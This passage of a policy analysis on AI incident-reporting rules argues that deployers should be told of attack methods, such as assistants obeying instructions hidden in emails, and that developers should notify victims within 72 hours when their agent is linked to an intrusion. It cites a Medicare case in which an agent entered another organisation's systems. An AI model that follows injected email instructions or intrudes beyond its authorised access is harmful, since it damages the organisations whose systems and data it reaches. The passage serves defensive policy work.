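Model providers gain the most from GovAI's plan to share lessons across the industry, but would also bear most of the burden. Deployers gain the least from the existing AI laws. A retailer needs to know that assistants like its own follow instructions hidden in emails, but no authority in the table has to tell it. The authorities could correct this without identifying anyone by publishing the attack method and a recommended defence soon after receiving a report. California's annual summary will come too late for that purpose.

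Affected outsiders have a more urgent need to be told. Under both SB 53 and the AI Act, a developer can meet its reporting duty without telling the organisation whose systems its agent entered. A law could require the developer to contact a known victim within 72 hours of linking its agent to the intrusion, even if the cause is still unknown. This would avoid the Forum's main objections because it would not give authorities more reports to handle or require early conclusions. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, but still eight weeks after the break-in, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not make a company look for intrusions.
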